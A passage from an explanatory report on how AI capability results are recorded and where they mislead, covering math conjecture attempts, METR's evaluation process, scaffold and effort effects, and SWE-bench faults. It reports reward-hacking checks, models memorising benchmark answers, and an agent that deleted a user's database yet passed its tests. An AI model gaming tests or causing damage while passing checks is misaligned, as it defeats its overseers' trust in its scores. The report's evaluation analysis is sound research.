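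Public lists rarely record what models have failed to do. Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its Open Problems site in June 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*, though it still tests new models on the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom come closer to a public list of what models can't do. They chose 68 conjectures from Bloom's website that were open in August 2026, and published the computer-readable statements and the scaffold, so anyone can try a newer model on the same statements. GPT-6 Astra failed on 63 of the 68. For 56 of those 63, the researchers ran between two and five attempts to completion, making 172 failures in all.

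### What a good entry records

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Tao explained why announced successes are weak evidence of AI's general abilities. Companies don't announce failures. They often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, and they publish too little for readers to tell how much mathematicians guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody gives different models the same problems under the same conditions. A list entry should therefore state the date, the model, the human help, the number of attempts, the cost, the method of verification and what is new in the result.

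**Attempts and cost.** Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of their 68 conjectures, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. The researchers then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five:

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
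|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts column shows that the model solved two of these five problems every time, which is the consistency the LessWrong user asked for, but was less reliable on the other three. An ordinary list would omit this difference. The costs are also misleading by themselves, because no successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

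**Human help.** Much of what people now do with models doesn't fit a label of either "human" or "AI". In August 2026 Epoch AI credited humans with solving one of its open math problems, about the Mathieu group M23, because one of the solvers had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's. A month later it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where people directed the work but probably would not have succeeded without AI. It reclassified several problems, so counts of "AI solutions" from before September are not comparable with later ones.

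**Verification.** A Lean proof is the strongest kind of check, provided that the Lean statement matches the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker that compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions and reruns the proof in a separate environment. Bloom reviewed the statements that software had translated into Lean.

**Novelty** is the hardest field to fill in on the day of an announcement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave most of the other details. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and each argument had a Lean proof. OpenAI also wrote that nobody had made progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts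 who read the papers found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper citation. The Lean proofs could not have revealed this, because Lean checks only whether an argument is valid.

### The Navier–Stokes result as an entry

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem with a million-dollar prize asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof came from an internal model that the company had begun training on 28 August, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*.

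Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the work took 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalising and checking the proof. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents were involved. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. An entry of "88 hours" in the cost field would therefore be inadequate without the number of agents.

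The human contribution is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem with AI agents for about a year. Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of building on their work without credit, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company tried the problem because of online rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a problem of this class. Even by Altman's account, people gave the model some help by choosing a problem they had reason to think AI could solve. An accurate entry would record the accusation and the denial without deciding who deserves credit.

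Peter Woit of Columbia University proposed in *A Modest Proposal* requiring mathematicians who use AI agents to describe their method as experimental scientists do, including which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. This record would help others reuse the method. It would also settle some disputes over who found a result first, but not all, because a model's training data may contain traces of other people's work.

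Verification is less of a problem, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The entry can therefore record the problem as solved, but it should cite the Lean proof as the evidence and not refer readers to the paper for an explanation of that proof. The novelty field also needs a note that Buckmaster and Alpöge later released, on 20 November, a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without any outside force, as Tao described that month.

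### The 1809 letter as an entry

AFP reported in October 2026 that an engineer, Carter Church, had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. This is close to what the LessWrong user wanted, because a student can understand it in one sentence. The six-hour figure doesn't show how much of the method came from Church, how many other letters the model had failed to decode, or what the tokens cost. If someone else gave the same model only a transcription of the letter, the result could partly show how much the decoding depended on Church's help.

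No program can certify a reading of an old letter the way one can certify a mathematical proof. The main test is whether a simple key turns the whole text into sensible language. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy implies that around 28 letters of English are normally enough to leave only one that produces readable text. Codes in which hundreds of numbers stand for syllables, words and names need far longer texts, and a solver who may adjust the key freely can make a short message mean almost anything. A good entry would therefore include the full key and the decoded text, and note whether names and events in it agree with other records from 1809. It would also note whether historians already had an unencrypted copy of the letter.

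### What examples add to scores

Scores can hide important results. GPT-6 Astra scored only 3% on the Erdős conjectures, but each of the two solutions that counted would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. The score also excludes the model's most historic result, the disproof of a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The model found it during the same run, but the solution cost $405 and the limit was $300.

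Experts can also read a solution and judge what kind of thinking it contains, which a percentage score doesn't show. Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 consist of three distinct arguments. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) summarized mathematicians' view that AI's insights so far are the sort people regularly have. According to the same article, evaluators will probably rely more on repeated case studies for messy work that has no answer key. Its example is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

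The main weakness of examples is still their bias towards successes, which can distort when a model seems to have gained an ability as well as how often it seems to succeed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI announced in August that its model had proved that "non-sofic groups" exist, users got two models that were already public to prove the same thing in ordinary chat windows. Knowing that a proof existed may have helped them. Even so, the date on the original entry may reflect when somebody thought to ask more than when a model was first able to answer.

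## How does a test result become an entry, and what can make it misleading?

Most catalogue entries are test scores. Even a precise-looking score such as 62.7% depends on the evaluators' judgement, and people often leave out the choices behind it when they copy it into a table. METR, the evaluation group known for its trend line in task length, describes its process in enough detail for outsiders to follow a model from first access to published score.

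### From a new model to a published number

METR tests models on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. It reports a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that it expects a model to complete with 50% probability. To measure how long people take, it pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. Where this gives no reliable time, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

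When a new model arrives, the process described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has five steps:

1. Staff set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. An unreleased model may need access controls and fixes for an unfamiliar interface. For an open-weight model, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and stores no data, because some of the tasks are private.
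2. They elicit the model's abilities on a small development set of tasks. At this stage they choose a scaffold and adjust it to remove failures that have little to do with the model's ability.
3. They run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time. This makes about 1,000 runs.
4. They check for reward hacking and for runs in which the model had too few tokens. Language models, keyword searches and staff all flag suspicious runs.
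5. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. The results then go through METR's statistical analysis.

Separating the two sets of tasks prevents staff from adjusting the scaffold until it suits the test questions. The six runs per task show how consistent a model is. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With one run per task, METR could not have distinguished these groups.

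The whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or a task needs repair, though in theory the 1,000 runs need only about a day. Because of the last two steps, the published number also depends partly on reviewers' opinions of what counts as cheating.

METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes tests that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and publishes a result once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. A model's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is weak. For example, after METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it still named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on the page as recent models without a measurement.

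Published entries can also change. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, and in May it added a notice that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone who had copied the earlier numbers into another catalogue would have needed to notice both changes to keep it accurate.

### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, expresses a test result as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

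score = h(θ; p, r, j) + error

Here θ is the ability of a particular model on a particular date. The protocol p includes the prompts and the scaffold, r is the resource budget, and j is the judge or scoring procedure. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark and turns these inputs into a number. Ability may have several dimensions, so θ need not be a single quantity.

The formula is a kind of checklist; Costa does not estimate h from data. A reader can attribute a difference between two scores to the models only if everything else in the formula is the same. In METR's process, staff settle most of p when they choose a scaffold, the token limit is part of r, and the reviewers are part of j.

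*Understanding AI Benchmarks* gives a similar formula of model, settings, harness and scoring, but Costa adds the benchmark version and the date. A difference in either can make a launch chart misleading. If a company compares its new model's score with a rival's from several months ago, someone may have repaired faulty tasks in between, so the two scores would come from slightly different tests. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* also warns that the model a company tests before release may differ from the one it later sells under the same name.

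### The same model with a different scaffold

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one scaffold and 70.3% with another.

With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, the model can keep notes of its choice, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted scaffold uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it gets too long. The difference was even larger for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% on the adapted scaffold and 49.8% on the standard one.

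The choice can also change which company appears to be ahead. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard scaffold with 81.2%. A catalogue with only standard results would therefore put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. A catalogue that used each model's best published score, mixing the two kinds of result, would put GPT-6.2 Astra first without showing whether Fable 5.2 could have done as well under the same conditions.

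OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with its own settings. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it needed a standard setup without provider-specific settings to compare models fairly. The Decoder reports a further dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked some features. If it had, even the standard setup might have favoured some models.

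OpenAI has the better argument about how to measure what a model can do, because letting a model keep its own reasoning between moves reveals nothing about the games. The standard score is more useful for comparing models that must work with the same limited memory.

ARC Prize now reports both results and labels the scaffold used for each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this practice began with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. Under its published policy, ARC Prize also gives models no extra tools, such as code execution, unless the test's public configuration file states otherwise. Readers can watch replays of the runs. These measures help only if people who copy a score also copy its label.

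### The same model with more effort

Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six settings with both scaffolds (costs to the nearest $100):

| Effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
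| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Effort changed the score by as much as 45 percentage points with the standard scaffold, but by about three with the adapted one. The effect of effort depends on the scaffold, so nobody can correct for the two separately by adding a fixed number of points for each.

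The maximum effort setting cost the least with both scaffolds, probably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer moves. With the standard scaffold, the low setting did worse than no reasoning, but that may be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. The scores with the adapted scaffold are also too close together for single runs to show which setting is best. The policy also limits the cost of a run to $10,000, but by ARC Prize's own figures all twelve of these results cost more.

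Effort also has a large effect on scores for ordinary office work. GDPval-AA, one of Artificial Analysis's tests, rates models on the professional documents and other outputs they produce. Claude Opus 5 led it in July 2026 with 1,861 points at maximum effort, 114 more than Claude Fable 5 in second place. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5's score varied by 407 points across effort levels, while the number of output tokens varied about eightfold. Under the usual chess rating formula, a 407-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. At its lowest effort level, Opus 5 would have ranked far below Fable 5.

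However, raising the effort setting can stop improving scores. In tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, Opus 5's scores fell slightly at the two highest effort settings, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

The simplest remedy is to include the setting in the model's name, as Artificial Analysis does with "Claude Opus 5 (max)". A full entry would also list the tokens used and the cost. Even then, a developer can hide some of the effort. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes companies running several copies of a model in parallel, combining their answers, and reporting the result as one attempt.

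### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them. On SWE-bench Verified, instead of cancelling out, the two together made the scores increasingly meaningless.

The original SWE-bench of 2023 took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and models could not see the tests that graded their fixes. Many of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers assigned to each. OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which AI developers then adopted as a standard measure of programming ability.

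By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It covers the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

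The most common fault, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. One problem's tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs in a mathematics library when its description covered only one.

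About 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models were already close to that, and further gains would be hard to explain by better programming alone.

Models could also pass unfair tests if they remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, enough to add about six percentage points to a score on a 500-problem benchmark. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

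OpenAI then searched for contamination. GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, trying different prompts to draw out details that they could have learned only in training. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced wording from the description and the original fix when given only a problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix exactly. These examples show that contamination affected models from three competing developers, but not how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised.

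In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but switching tests did not solve the problem. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731. A closer review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken problems, while software engineers found 249.

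At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 problems. Even by the lower count of faults, only 531 problems are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these have lenient tests that accept an incomplete repair. But the agents' review found only about 30 such problems, so the model must also have passed some with unfair tests or misleading descriptions, by guessing well or by remembering. The audit of SWE-bench Verified had less chance of finding lenient tests because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

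OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and now favours tests that experienced programmers write specifically to evaluate models. Problem reports from open-source projects come from long discussions between people, and the tests attached to them check one particular repair, so neither was meant for evaluating models. Models have also made audits easier, because they can read the descriptions, tests and attempted solutions for hundreds of problems.

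Even private questions can leak, since testers have to send them to the model's provider. ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" for this reason. It requires providers not to store the questions, introduces a new version of the test about once a year, and compares scores on the semi-private questions with scores on its public ones. A change in the usual gap can be a sign that the semi-private questions have leaked.

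### Academic papers about old models

An accurate score can still mislead if readers take it for a result about current AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, on medical diagnosis without reasoning or tools. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails".

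To find out how common such mismatches are, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic literature for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 evaluated language models. For 12,668 of those, the researchers could compare the tested model with the best public model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

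The size of the gap is less certain than its existence because most papers did not state when the tests took place, and the researchers had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested models with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller because authors who record the date are also more careful to choose a recent model, or the estimated dates for the other papers may be too late, which would make the models look older than they were at the time of testing. Either way, 3.52 is the safer figure for papers with known dates, and any report of the 10.45 figure should mention that it relies on estimated dates.

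Part of the gap comes from delay, because models become outdated while researchers write and publish. Another part comes from testing a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is already available. Missing details make both problems hard for readers to notice. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the test dates, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. The researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested.

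None of this proves that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, and some failures might persist. They propose a 13-item checklist on which authors would record details such as the model's version and settings. They want journals to enforce it, and funders to require it for grants and pay for access to better models. An accompanying website lets readers enter a paper's identifier and see how far its models were from the frontier. The delay between testing and publication, which may be a year or more, is a reason for catalogues to record the two dates separately.

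### From test tasks to real work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and have results that a program can check. The people timed for comparison have as little background information as the model. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or an outside contractor, and expects that someone who knew the project would often finish sooner.

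Automatic grading makes this difference larger. A script may accept code that passes its tests but is hard to read, lacks documentation or causes damage elsewhere. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes an extreme case in which an agent deletes a user's database and then passes the test with correct code. AI agents performed substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. OpenAI takes a similar approach in GDPval, a test in which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the complete result. This approach catches more faults but takes a lot of expert time.

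A more direct method is to measure whether AI helps people at work. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The result became outdated as the tools improved, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, but the two groups gave different answers:

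| Developers | Estimated change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include no change. METR believes that the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because more developers found AI so useful that they refused to join a trial that required them to do half their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

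Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not easily report how long a task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless summarises the new data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration". This conclusion rests largely on interviews and the likely direction of the bias, since the measured times alone are compatible with no speed-up.

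METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, or assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

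Another approach starts from how much work people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, the METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. The estimate also depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which would not be true if models write more lines to do the same work. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

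## Which kinds of capability do the catalogues cover?

Public catalogues cover language, mathematics and programming much better than physical work, long jobs with unclear goals, or anything that is hard to grade. The way a catalogue divides up ability affects how easily readers notice these gaps. Some catalogues start from human psychology, others from occupations, dangers or open questions, and the same test result can mean something different in each.

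### By human mental abilities

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed psychological scheme, dividing ability into 14 domains and 91 subskills. The team took candidate abilities from psychology textbooks, and ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature for definitions and ways to assess them. The team dropped abilities with no counterpart in a language model's behaviour, such as fine motor control, but kept cultural competence and moral reasoning because people increasingly use models where these matter.

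The 14 domains form three layers. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer contains reasoning, emotion, two kinds of language ability, and theory of mind, which is working out what others know, believe and want. The top layer contains planning, creativity, social reasoning, cultural competence, moral reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). The layers are meant to help explain failures. If a model misjudges whether someone acted wrongly, its moral reasoning may be poor, or it may have misunderstood what the person believed at the time. A separate theory-of-mind test could help distinguish these two causes.

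Researchers used three AI models to label the abilities studied in 31,505 papers from four major conferences between 2023 and 2025. A fourth model decided the 8,583 cases in which the first three disagreed too much. About half of the papers, 15,934, were about language models. Of these, 22.3% directly studied the meaning of language, 21.3% reasoning, 13.5% planning and decision-making, and 12.3% perception. Social reasoning, emotion, theory of mind, moral reasoning, cultural competence and creativity each appeared in fewer than 2%.

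The totals also don't show how narrowly some domains are covered. Nearly all the papers on attention studied how models select relevant information, but only 21.9% studied whether models stay focused over a long period. Every paper on moral reasoning looked at moral judgement, and 11% also looked at whether a model acts on its judgement.

These figures count papers, so they show which capabilities researchers study, not how well models perform. The labels were only lightly checked, by two experts who reviewed 50 papers. The agreement score was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but it seems to measure the experts' agreement with each other, not with the models. Fang and colleagues did not test whether the lower layers support the higher ones in a language model. Some of their definitions still describe people, such as a perception subskill defined as turning sensory input into "neural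 activity".

Google DeepMind has a simpler scheme of ten faculties. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people each system beats. They find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Three of these four are also among the less studied domains in the Fudan University team's count.

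### A single score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

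| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The separate scores are more informative than the totals. For example, GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. The scores are more than a year old, so they don't show what current frontier models can do.

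Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on storing memories would still get nine points for speed, though it could not retain anything between sessions. This is a good reason to distrust the intermediate totals, but a weaker objection to the definition itself, because a system with no long-term memory could never reach 100.

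*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that fixing the domains in advance stops anyone from declaring success after seeing which tests a system happens to pass. But covering many domains doesn't show that an ability carries over to unfamiliar conditions. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

### The OECD's five levels

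The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes physical abilities in its AI Capability Indicators. It rates AI from 1 to 5 in nine domains, where level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts language, creativity, vision, and the combined domain of knowledge, learning and memory at level 3. It puts social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence at level 2.

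These ratings are for the best AI system of any kind, so they are easy to misread as ratings of language models. Creativity is rated level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models are typically at level 2. In problem solving, the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1, below older programs that follow explicit logical rules.

About 30 experts developed the scales and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The experts used benchmark results where they could, but relied on expert judgement for social interaction and creativity, which the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges lack formal tests. The clustering at levels 2 and 3 arises partly because the experts put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones.

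The ratings describe AI in November 2024, before most reasoning models were released, so anyone who quotes the levels should give that date. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

### By occupation

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. They were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. An occupation counted as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks.

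Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design, and often comes with reference files. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's product with a human expert's without being told which is which. In the 2025 results, graders judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products to be as good as the expert's or better.

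GDPval tests models on economically valuable tasks, but it covers only part of each job. The tasks come with complete instructions, and models did worse when given less context. The tasks also exclude work that depends on talking to other people, unwritten knowledge or proprietary software, so matching the experts on every task would not show that a model could do their jobs.

The tasks take professionals seven hours on average, but a few very long ones raise that figure. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. It also introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks with a median of four hours. GDPWorks adds 36 occupations, such as environmental scientist and purchasing manager, bringing the total to 80.

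*The OECD AI exposure measure* combines the psychological and occupational approaches by comparing the OECD's ratings with the abilities each occupation needs, so it goes out of date when the ratings do. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that depend on understanding people, making complex decisions and taking responsibility.

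### By risk

Safety evaluators group capabilities by the harm they could enable. The usual headings are biology and chemistry, cyber attacks, autonomy, and persuasion. The UK's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the first three in detail. Many developers use similar headings for their capability thresholds.

The headings make sense together only as a list of dangers, since biology is a field of knowledge, persuasion is an effect on people, and autonomy is a way of working. Grouping capabilities by danger directs attention to the steps where an attacker would fail without a model's help, so a test of whether a model can rescue a failed laboratory experiment matters more than a test of general biology. The catalogues also leave out most of what people use models for, such as accounting and translation, because few people expect these uses to cause a catastrophe.

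### By open question

Epoch AI took another approach in August 2026, when it published nine questions that it wants benchmarks to help answer:

1. Can AI do whole jobs, including the messy parts?
2. Is it improving in areas where a large economic effect is likely, such as cyber security and computer use?
3. Is the gap between leading and trailing models the same in every field?
4. Why do models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others?
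5. Can AI do AI research?
6. Can it learn from repeated attempts at a task?
7. How much does it gain from longer thinking?
8. Do skills from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, carry over to unfamiliar tasks?
9. Can it produce new ideas?

Questions 3, 4, 7 and 8 are about patterns across many results rather than particular abilities, so no single benchmark could answer them. Question 4, for instance, has at least two possible answers. There may be a general ability behind all the scores, like the one IQ tests try to measure in people, or AI companies may be working on every field at once.

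### One ability in six schemes

Suppose a model can find a security flaw in a program. Each scheme would classify this differently:

| Scheme | Where the ability belongs | What a good result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues' 14 domains | Mainly reasoning, with some attention and planning | The model can reason about causes and effects in code |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains | No domain of its own; partly reasoning and working memory | Little, since the definition leaves out specialised job skills |
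| OECD's nine domains | Problem solving | AI may be closer to the next level |
| GDPval | A software developer's work | The model's work is as useful as a professional's |
| Risk | Cyber attacks | The model could help an attacker |
| Epoch AI's questions | Question 2, or question 5 if the flaw is in software for AI research | AI may soon affect security or speed up its own development |

A refusal to look for the flaw would count as a failure in GDPval, but a safety evaluator could not take it as a sign that the model is unable to find the flaw.

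### Letting models propose the tests

All these schemes depend on people to think of the right tests, so they can miss abilities that nobody expected. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a method in which one model, the "scientist", generates tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist writes the instructions and a scoring method for each task, then refines the tasks based on the subject's performance to find interesting or surprising results.

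In a simple task, the model being tested might have to repeat "Hello, world!" exactly, and a program can check the answer by comparing strings. For open-ended tasks, a model judges the answer. The argument is that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one.

That argument fails if the question is faulty. *ProbeLLM* (2026) points out that an ambiguous prompt or a wrong answer key can make a correct response look like a failure. Its method divides a limited budget between exploring new topics and following up on failures it has already found. It bases each reported failure on a verifiable test case, then groups the failures into patterns that people can interpret.

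In *ProEval* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro wrote questions to expose the weaknesses of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Guided strategies for writing questions found more failures than random strategies did, especially in mathematics. But Gemini 3 Pro was the stronger model, and outside evaluators testing the best public model have no stronger one to write the questions or mark the answers. They need other checks, such as programs, proofs or human experts. For now, automated discovery is better at suggesting catalogue entries than at confirming them.

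### Computer use

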